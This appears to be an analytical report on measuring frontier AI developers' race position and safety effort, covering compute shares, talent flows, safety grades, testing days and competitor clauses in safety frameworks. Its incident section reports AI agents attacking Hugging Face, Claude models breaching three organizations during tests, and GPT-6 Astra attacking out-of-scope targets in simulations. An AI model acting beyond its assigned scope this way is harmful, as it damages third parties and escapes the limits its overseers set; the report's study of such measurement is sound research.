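Researchers who rank developers by computing power (*compute*) can overestimate how soon a trailing developer will catch up. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and said it would use them to train frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In early April 2026, Meta's best model was still 18.8 months behind the frontier.

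A developer needs months to turn compute and skilled researchers into a model, because it has to install the chips, run experiments, and train and test the model. These inputs may therefore show where a developer will stand in a year, but not where it stands now. Meta's case shows that such a forecast can be badly wrong.

Even a rough forecast of a developer's future position can help test whether laggards take more safety risk, because managers' decisions depend partly on their own forecasts. A laggard with a new data center may expect to catch up without cutting corners on safety, while one that can't get chips may think it has to cut corners to save time. Two developers that are equally far behind on a leaderboard could therefore behave differently for reasons the leaderboard doesn't show.

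### Chips owned, rented and used

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in *H100-equivalents*. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so one million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Google owns by far the most chips. At the end of 2025 it had about 5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 2.3 million for Meta and roughly 0.55 million for SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, so ranking developers by ownership would put these two at the bottom even though they have the best models.

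Owners also rent chips to their rivals. Anthropic uses some of Google's, which leaves fewer for Google DeepMind. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of its Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, so counting chips by owner would attribute compute to SpaceXAI that Anthropic was using.

A better measure is the compute each developer uses, whoever owns it. But this total includes *inference*, running finished models for customers, which reflects past success more than future position. OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. A company with few customers could use nearly all its chips to develop its next model.

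The compute gap between two developers can be larger or smaller when only R&D compute is counted. Epoch AI interprets press reports as showing that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D made up 60% of the two combined. If its chips were split the same way at the end of the year, Anthropic would have had about 0.7 million H100-equivalents for R&D, against about 0.9 million for OpenAI. That would be roughly 80% of OpenAI's R&D compute, whereas Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's total compute.

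### Epoch AI's estimates by company

The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute each developer used, in millions of H100-equivalents. The shares are of the five companies' combined total, not of the world's AI compute, most of which Epoch AI thinks goes to other uses.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Share, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
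| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 26% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 29% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 14% | 19% |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 17% | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 14% | 10% |

SpaceXAI tripled its compute in 2025 but lost share because the other four grew faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a slightly lower 2025 figure for SpaceXAI, 0.62 million. Race position is relative, so a test needs to use each developer's share of compute rather than the amount.

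The estimate for Google DeepMind shows where the wide intervals come from. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and its finance chief said that about half of its AI compute served the cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

> 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That makes about 1.6 million. But Epoch AI says both percentages involve significant guesswork, and DeepMind's actual share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. If the errors for OpenAI and DeepMind are independent and roughly lognormal, the chance that OpenAI used more is about 60%.

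Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute. The size of the gap is less clear, because the main evidence is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to play down a rival to them. The memo put Anthropic's data centers at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9. Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Some of the difference between these two percentages could be due to Anthropic using cheaper chips or adding most of its capacity late in the year.

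Estimates of change are even less reliable, which makes it harder to compare a developer with itself over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025 based on the company's electricity figures, but 3.2-fold based on its cloud spending. The two methods give nearly the same estimate for the end of 2025, while their estimates for the start of the year differ by about 30%.

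### The compute of one training run

All these figures measure capacity, or how fast a developer's chips could work. The training compute of a single model is an amount of work:

> training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × training time

An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them run at 30% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Running the same chips for 200 days would double the total. Final training runs also use only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

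Larger training runs don't always produce better models. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A researcher who ranked developers by the compute used in their latest big run would have recorded OpenAI as falling back while it led the field. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, its largest disclosed run of 2025, and never released it. Reliable public figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 are also scarce, since their developers have little reason to publish them.

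Still, a developer may need a minimum amount of compute to stay in the race. The forum post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* argued that only five companies pursuing AGI had access to enough compute for frontier training, and that this barrier was becoming insurmountable for newcomers. The five included xAI and Meta but not DeepSeek, yet at the end of August 2026 all three were 6.8 months behind the frontier.

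### Counting the people who move

The *net flow* from developer A to developer B is the number of people who move from A to B minus the number who move from B to A. A large company has more people who could leave, so a researcher has to correct the flow for headcount.

Suppose company A employs 4,000 engineers and company B employs 500. If 40 engineers leave A for B in one year and 5 go the other way, each company loses 1% of its engineers to the other. The raw counts, with a net flow of 35 to B and a ratio of 8 to 1, would make B seem far more attractive.

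That correction can go too far, because a move also requires a vacancy. If A hired 1,200 engineers that year and B hired 600, A's engineers had half as many openings at B as B's engineers had at A, but they moved at the same rate. By this reasoning, B was the more attractive employer after all.

The headcounts are hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's staff includes many people in support roles, whereas Google may not count people in those roles as AI staff.

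### Moves between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The best-known figures on talent flows come from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025). It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire attributes part of the second ratio to DeepMind's larger team, which suggests it did not correct for headcount. If DeepMind had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, for instance, the corrected ratio would still favor Anthropic, but only by a little under 4 to 1.

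The same report compared retention, the share of new employees who were still at the company two years later. Retention was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, these figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so most of them joined before GPT-4 was released.

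SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. None of these labs is on the report's short list of SignalFire's notable investments, but the report promotes the data platform that the firm uses to find deals and help its startups recruit. The retention data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always keep up to date.

The figures did indicate that Anthropic was rising. It took the lead on ECI in June 2026, 13 months after SignalFire published them. But its lag first grew, reaching 7.3 months in November 2025, so anyone who used the talent flow to judge its current position would have been wrong for most of those 13 months.

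### Newer figures on talent

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) has no new ratios for moves between the labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies and found that DeepMind's hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic.

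A high ratio can simply mean that a company is growing quickly. Zeki puts annual growth in these roles since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 27% for DeepMind. If both companies lost 10% of their staff in a year while growing at those rates, Anthropic would hire about 16 people for each one who left and DeepMind about 4. Their different growth rates would therefore produce most of the difference between their ratios even if their employees were equally content.

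The results also depend on whom the researcher counts. In SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), Anthropic was growing its engineering team two to three times faster than it was losing engineers. Zeki's ratio for the same year is several times higher, probably in part because it covers a narrower group of jobs. Neither SignalFire nor Zeki gives an error range.

Counting only moves between labs also leaves out many hires. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer found that Anthropic recruits most often from Google (including DeepMind), followed by Meta, Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI isn't among the six main sources it lists.

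In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to map the moves of people in AI jobs from 2010 to 2022. They scored each firm's place in the network with PageRank, which gives more credit for attracting people from central firms. When a firm's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value (including debt) was about 2.3% higher the next year, even after they accounted for the size of its AI workforce.

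That is some evidence that talent flows contain information about a company's prospects that headcounts miss. But the effect is small, the data end in the year ChatGPT came out, and market value isn't the same as model capability. A developer can also be central to the network without gaining more people than it loses. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) puts OpenAI at the center of the moves between frontier developers because it has had both more arrivals and more departures than the others.

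### When people leave over safety

People may also change jobs because of a developer's safety practices, which is a worse problem for talent flows than noise. Safety effort is the outcome the test is meant to explain, so it must not influence the measure of position.

If 20 researchers resign in protest after a developer cuts its testing, a study that measures position by the net flow of researchers would record that the developer had lost ground and was making less safety effort. This would seem to support the claim that trailing developers take more risk, even if the developer's models were as far ahead as before. Similarly, a developer admired for its caution may attract researchers and be mistaken for a leader.

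Measuring talent flow before the release does not rule out the possibility that a cut to testing caused the departures, since employees often learn about such a cut well before outsiders do. Leaving safety researchers out of the count helps a little, but engineers on other teams may resign for the same reason. When safety researchers leave, the developer's safety effort falls whether or not anyone decided to reduce it.

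The motives behind the departures from DeepMind are hard to separate. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers, low morale, the appeal of shares in companies that had yet to go public, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Zeki's researchers also suspected that DeepMind's stricter publication rules played a part. According to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites, those rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. Researchers who left because they could no longer publish such work would be reacting to a change in openness about risk, but the data don't distinguish them from those who left because Google was behind.

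### The four measures side by side

| | Capability ranking | Lag in months | Compute share | Talent flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Order of developers' best released models | Distance behind the frontier | Resources for future models | Where skilled people want to work |
| Delay | None for released models, but it misses those that developers withhold | Same as for rankings | Runs months ahead of capability, but estimates for the end of 2025 came out in September 2026 | May run a year ahead; retention looks back two years or more |
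| Error | Leading models often tie | 4.3 to 6.8 months for Google in August 2026 | About 25% either way for OpenAI; from 36% below to 61% above for Google DeepMind | Unknown, and large between data companies |
| Ease of manipulation | High, through private tests and training on benchmarks | High, for the same reasons | Low for working chips, higher for announced plans | Fairly low, though pay and noncompete agreements affect it |
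| Public availability | Frequent updates | Anyone can calculate it from public scores | Five American developers, mainly at year-end | Occasional reports from data companies |
| Theory it suits | Rank matters, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile | Distance matters, as for Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues | Resources matter, as in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | Perceived position matters, as for Emery-Xu and colleagues |

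Lag in months is the best main measure for testing the claim, because the claim is about falling further behind. Rankings don't show how far behind a developer is, and they can change within weeks. Compute share would work better as a second variable that separates trailing developers with good prospects from those without. It can't replace lag, partly because it is closely tied to company size, which may itself affect safety effort.

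### September 2026

In September 2026, a developer's position in the race depended heavily on the measure used. Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, but SpaceXAI's best model at the end of August scored only 156 on ECI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it was released a few days later. Meta paid $15 billion in a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and Mark Zuckerberg promised its researchers "industry-leading levels of compute", but its best model scored 155.

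The table uses the latest figures from just before Astra's release, which put OpenAI back in first place on ECI. Chip counts are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The hiring ratios are for 2025, except for DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026.

| Developer | Chips owned | Compute used | ECI, 31 August | Lag in months | Hires per leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very few | 1.19 | 162.5 | 0 | 22 |
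| OpenAI | Very few | 1.74 | 161.7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 (all of Google) | 1.58 | 157.1 | 5.9 | About 2 |
| SpaceXAI | About 0.55 | 0.64 | 156.2 | 6.8 | No figure |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.00 | 155.2 | 6.8 | 3 |

If a study called the top two developers leaders and the other three laggards, the leaders would be Google and Meta by chips owned, OpenAI and Google by compute used, and Anthropic and OpenAI by capability or hiring. Four of the five companies would be leaders on at least one measure and laggards on another. SpaceXAI would be a laggard on every measure in the table for which it has a figure, although it had the largest data center.

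Google's position varies the most across these measures. It owns by far the most chips and may have used the most, but it was almost six months behind on capability and had the lowest hiring ratio. Meta drops from second on ownership to fourth on use because almost half of its working chips probably ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. SpaceXAI's record-breaking site added little to its share because one huge data center is only part of the industry's compute, and OpenAI rented more in total from its suppliers.

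The compute figures were eight months old by September, and Anthropic had been catching up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If OpenAI kept to that plan, Anthropic was spending around 80% as much, compared with 42% in 2025.

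SpaceXAI's compute had grown too, to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, not counting what Anthropic rented. But SpaceX had also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October, for $920 million a month. Perhaps it needed the money, or perhaps its AI developers couldn't make good use of all the chips they had. If a lack of chips wasn't holding SpaceXAI back, more chips would not have helped it catch up, and it might have been more tempted to save time on testing. A researcher who looked only at the growth in compute might then have missed that pressure and expected the company to catch up.

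## Measuring the safety risk a developer takes

Testing whether trailing developers take more safety risk also requires measuring what each developer does about safety. Measuring how dangerous its models are instead would be misleading.

### Less effort can still mean less danger

Suppose that people try to use AI models to carry out serious cyberattacks. The expected number of successful attacks is

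> attempts × share that gets past the safeguards × chance that the attempt then succeeds

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Attempts | Get past safeguards | Then succeed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leader | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Careless laggard | 1,000 | 50% | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Same laggard, after weakening its safeguards | 1,000 | 80% | 0.5% | 4 |
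| Same laggard, after catching up | 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 80 |

The careless laggard's safeguards let through ten times as many attempts as the leader's, but its model is so much less useful to attackers that it contributes to half as many successful attacks. When the laggard weakens its safeguards further, as the claim predicts, it is still less dangerous than the leader. The claim is about safety effort, which here means the quality of the safeguards. A researcher who counted successful attacks would conclude that the leader takes more risk and would miss the laggard's change in behavior.

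The last row shows why a laggard's safety effort matters even while its model is weak. If the laggard catches up and keeps the same safeguards, its model becomes 16 times as dangerous as the leader's.

Effort is not a perfect measure of carelessness either. A developer may reasonably decide that a model weaker than several already in public use needs less testing, so a researcher can compare models of similar capability. xAI's Grok 4 scored almost the same on ECI as OpenAI's o3, so the fair comparison is with OpenAI's testing of o3, not of whatever it released that summer. Even then, the follower has a small excuse for testing less, because people already have some experience with a model of that strength.

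### Grades from a panel of experts

The best-known attempt to score developers on safety is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents and a survey of the companies to fill in 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

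| Developer | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D | No |
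| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | New | F | D- | No |

(Anyone reusing these grades should copy them from the institute's own table. Its running text gives OpenAI a C+, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swaps the ranks of DeepSeek and Z.ai.)

These grades partly measure how much a company discloses. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. One of its indicators is whether the company answered the survey, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit directly and also leaves gaps in the evidence for other indicators. xAI didn't answer this time, after answering for every earlier edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its silence can't explain the whole fall, because the graders also criticized its conduct, citing, among other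 things, reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

The graders also knew which company they were grading. An expert who considers Anthropic careful and xAI reckless may interpret the same ambiguous evidence differently for each. The institute could remove company names from the evidence, but experts would probably recognize many of the models anyway. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts agreed.

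For a test based on releases, the Risk Assessment grade is the most relevant, because it covers the testing that a company did on its current flagship model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, which makes it hard to find differences between them. Two of the domain's six indicators can't separate any of the nine companies, because none reported an independent review of its safety evaluations and none ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. The models also differed in age. The institute assessed xAI on Grok 4.1, whose model card dates from November 2025, although xAI had released Grok 4.20 in February.

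Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the institute's approach doesn't suit how the company develops models. The complaint is partly fair, since Mistral releases open models and can't monitor how people use them. But the lack of monitoring is also a reason to test open models more thoroughly before release.

### Ratings of written promises

Many developers publish a *safety framework*, a document explaining how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these documents for SaferAI, a French nonprofit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best parts of all 12 would have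 scored 54%.

SaferAI's scores are easier to check than the Future of Life Institute's grades because Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. But the scores measure what a company has written. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, a company got 0% on a criterion that its framework didn't mention, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Google DeepMind scored 20%, slightly below Meta. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments.

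The law may widen the gap between what developers promise and what they do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less even if they intend to do just as much. A revised framework could then score lower because of legal caution, without the developer taking more safety risk.

The two sets of scores are not independent evidence, because the Future of Life Institute based its framework domain on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though its own panel assigned the grades. If the same company ranks first in both, part of the agreement comes from that shared material.

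Weakened commitments seem to be a more direct sign of falling effort, but only for companies that made commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Some of the revised promises depend on what rivals do. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a framework, so counting weakened or dropped promises would make them look like the most reliable of the nine companies.

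Revisions have dates, so they are still useful for comparing a developer with itself over time. But it is hard to decide which revisions count as retreats. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment without a list of changes and the reasons for them.

### Days of testing

The time outside experts get with a model before its release comes closer to measuring effort. The Future of Life Institute asked each company for the longest period of continuous access it had given any outside tester. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported more than two weeks but no more than three. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing, and the institute has no figure for the other six companies.

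We can learn little even from the two answers. OpenAI's answer would stay the same if it cut the longest period from 21 days to 15, or if one tester got 15 days and all the others got three.

Outsiders can also misjudge a developer's testing effort by counting how many groups tested its model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did not formally evaluate GPT-5.5 because it was short of capacity and already working on a longer project with OpenAI. A researcher who counted testers would have wrongly attributed METR's absence to a lack of effort by OpenAI.

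Governments can also delay a model's release. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and released it publicly on 9 July. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the US government had asked for the limited preview so that it could assess the model. It had previously asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A study that counted those 13 days as OpenAI's own safety effort would credit the company for the government's caution. Because officials pay most attention to the strongest models, this mistake would make leaders look more careful than laggards.

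Counting the days before public release also leaves out the risk from a company's own use of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cause harm even if it is never offered to customers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished with GPT-5.5 only after its own staff were using the model widely. Meta said its outside tests of Muse Spark were complete before its staff used the model widely. By this measure Meta, which trails OpenAI, was the more careful of the two, but two releases are very little evidence.

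### Missing and late system cards

A researcher can easily record whether a developer published a system card and how many days after the model's release it appeared, and the developer's reputation doesn't affect either measurement.

However, we can't judge the quality of the testing from the publication date. A company could test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a long card on release day that describes a week of hurried work. Scoring the contents of these documents helps somewhat. For example, Meta's report on Muse Spark covers the risk that the model could speed up AI research beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 doesn't mention AI research.

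The researcher also has to decide which releases need a full card. Google DeepMind published a short card for Gemini 3.1 Pro and referred readers to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship model under its safety framework. It also told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the safety tests, and that the card didn't mention them. Whether the card is incomplete depends on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is a new model. The researcher should set a rule for this before looking at the cards, such as treating a model as new if it raises the developer's ECI score by at least two points.

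State laws will make system cards less informative about voluntary effort. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report on outside testing by the time they deploy a new frontier model. As these laws take effect, publishing a card on time will increasingly show only that a company obeys them.

### Staff and computing power

The share of staff or compute that a developer devotes to safety would measure its effort directly, but almost no figures exist. The Future of Life Institute asked the companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, and only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed team names.

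Better figures would still need careful interpretation. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 2,000 while its safety staff grows from 50 to 80, the safety share falls from 5% to 4% even though 30 more people work on safety. Companies would also disagree about whom to count. Z.ai's figure covers people who work on immediate problems such as blocking harmful requests, while another company might include researchers who study how future models could deceive their developers.

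Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors see confidential records, including records of how a company allocates its compute. Auditors could then apply one definition of safety work to every company. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can currently strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

### Why incident counts mislead

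Accidents seem like the most direct evidence of carelessness. But the number of incidents that the public hears about depends on much more than how careful a developer is:

> reported incidents = tests × chance of an incident per test × chance that someone notices × chance that someone discloses it

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a careful developer runs 1,000 risky tests a year, each with a 1% chance of an incident. It notices 90% of the incidents and discloses 90% of those, so the public hears about eight a year. A careless developer runs 200 tests a year, each with a 2% chance of an incident. It notices 30% of the incidents and discloses 30% of those, so the public hears about one every three years. The careful developer therefore appears to have over 20 times as many incidents, even though each of its tests is half as likely to cause one.

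Several incidents in 2026 illustrate these factors. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). A less capable model might have tried the same thing and failed, leaving nothing to report. The attack might also have gone unnoticed if the target had weaker monitoring. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

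Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these tests to April. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, so its experts gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies without knowing about any of the break-ins. Disclosing them made Anthropic's record look worse than that of a company that had kept similar break-ins quiet.

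If Google and Meta have reported fewer break-ins of this kind, that doesn't show that their tests were safer, because they may have run fewer hacking tests, used models less able to break out, or found fewer of the incidents that occurred. Their best-known incidents involve products. The institute's reviewers cited lawsuits that blame chatbots connected with Google for deaths and self-harm, a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and a lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of Adam Raine. The number of such incidents depends partly on how many people use a product.

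An incident rate from a standard test avoids some of these problems. AISI ran OpenAI's models in a simulated network with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because AISI counted every run, the comparison doesn't depend on the number of tests or on OpenAI's willingness to disclose. Capability could still affect it, because the rate doesn't show whether Astra attempted more attacks than Sol or was only better at completing them.

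### How each measure could bias a test

In the table, a bias "toward the claim" means that laggards would look less careful than they are, compared with leaders.

| Measure | What it records | Can reputation affect it? | Are leaders watched more closely? | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades | Conduct and disclosure | Yes | Yes, which reveals both good and bad conduct | Toward the claim, if laggards disclose less |
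| Framework ratings | Written promises | Somewhat | Little, since scorers read every document | Toward the claim, if laggards write less |
| Weakened commitments | Changes to promises | Somewhat | Yes, revisions by leaders get more attention | Against the claim, if leaders promised more |
| Days of testing | Conduct, where known | No | Yes, governments may add days | Toward the claim |
| System cards | Disclosure | Not for dates | Somewhat, since some laws cover only large developers | Toward the claim, if laggards publish less |
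| Staff and compute share | Conduct, but rarely public | No | Little | Unclear |
| Incident counts | Conduct, capability and disclosure | Yes, in press coverage | Yes | Against the claim |

Adding these measures into one score would not reliably cancel the biases, because nobody knows how large they are. Four simpler measures would suit a test better:

- **Days of outside testing.** Record the median number of days that outside testers had a near-final version of the model before its release, leaving out any delay that a government requested.
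- **Testing before internal use.** Record whether outside testers finished before the company's own staff began using the model widely.
- **Risk areas covered.** Count how many of four areas the developer had published test results for by release day: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and deception by the model.
- **Strength of safeguards.** Have one outside team attack every new model in the same way during its first week, and record how much it costs to make the model help with a fixed set of harmful tasks.

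All four measures depend on decisions the developer makes before releasing a model, so a researcher can match each measure with the developer's lag a few months earlier. None requires an expert to judge how responsible a company is. The number of risk areas covered still depends on what the developer discloses, but every developer has the same deadline and the same list of areas.

The safeguard test doesn't rely on anything the developer publishes, which makes it the best check on the other three. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, already runs a similar test. It tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get each model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Testing whether trailing developers take more safety risk would require the same estimates for their models.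 Open models would need a separate category, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

Testers could publish the testing dates that developers leave out. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive people, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark before their release. If Apollo published the start and end dates of each test, a researcher could compare how long it had with each model. This comparison would be much fairer than one between different testers, because Apollo's methods would be similar each time.

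Some values will still be missing, and a researcher should record "not disclosed" separately from "not done". Suppose a leader reports 18 days of outside testing and a laggard gives no figure. The gap is 18 days if the researcher enters zero for the laggard, and zero if the researcher assumes the laggard matched the leader. The researcher should run the analysis both ways and claim a difference only if it appears in both.

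## What developers' own policies say about rivals

Several frontier developers describe in their safety frameworks, the documents that SaferAI rated, how a rival's conduct may affect their own safeguards. Anthropic also describes what it will do if it is well ahead. A company can rewrite or ignore its framework, so these passages are only evidence of what its managers intend to do or want to be free to do.

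### The competitor clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published a framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly assess a model's risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

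These frameworks use *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI, the models of an earlier year, or the company's own previous model. If the baseline is a competitor's current model, a company's marginal risk can fall as soon as a competitor releases a dangerous model.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened this exception. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press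 the US government to act.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a line to its safety framework saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed the line that September. The September version still allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025 to its *Preparedness Framework*, which grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and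 share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

Under the same framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' deployed models whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This influence from rivals is less visible because OpenAI makes no specific promise to announce when it has changed the outcome.

Meta's February 2025 framework favors trailing developers the most. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. A trailing developer will rarely build such a model, because a more capable one usually exists elsewhere, though the other developer's safeguards may block the dangerous use. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with what is already available. Microsoft includes open-weight models in that comparison, and Amazon's wording could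 cover them.

### Who was behind when the clauses changed?

Developers loosened their written commitments in this way four times: Anthropic in October 2024, Google in February 2025, OpenAI in April 2025, and Anthropic again in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. Anthropic and Google trailed on ECI when they made their changes, while OpenAI was in the middle of its long lead. Trailing developers therefore made three of the four changes. We would expect about that many even if trailing had no effect on risk-taking, because four of the five American frontier developers are behind at any given time.

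Google was also behind when it removed its line in September 2025. xAI, which trailed throughout this period, is not among the six companies with a competitor clause. It may still react to its rivals, since a company can do that without a written clause.

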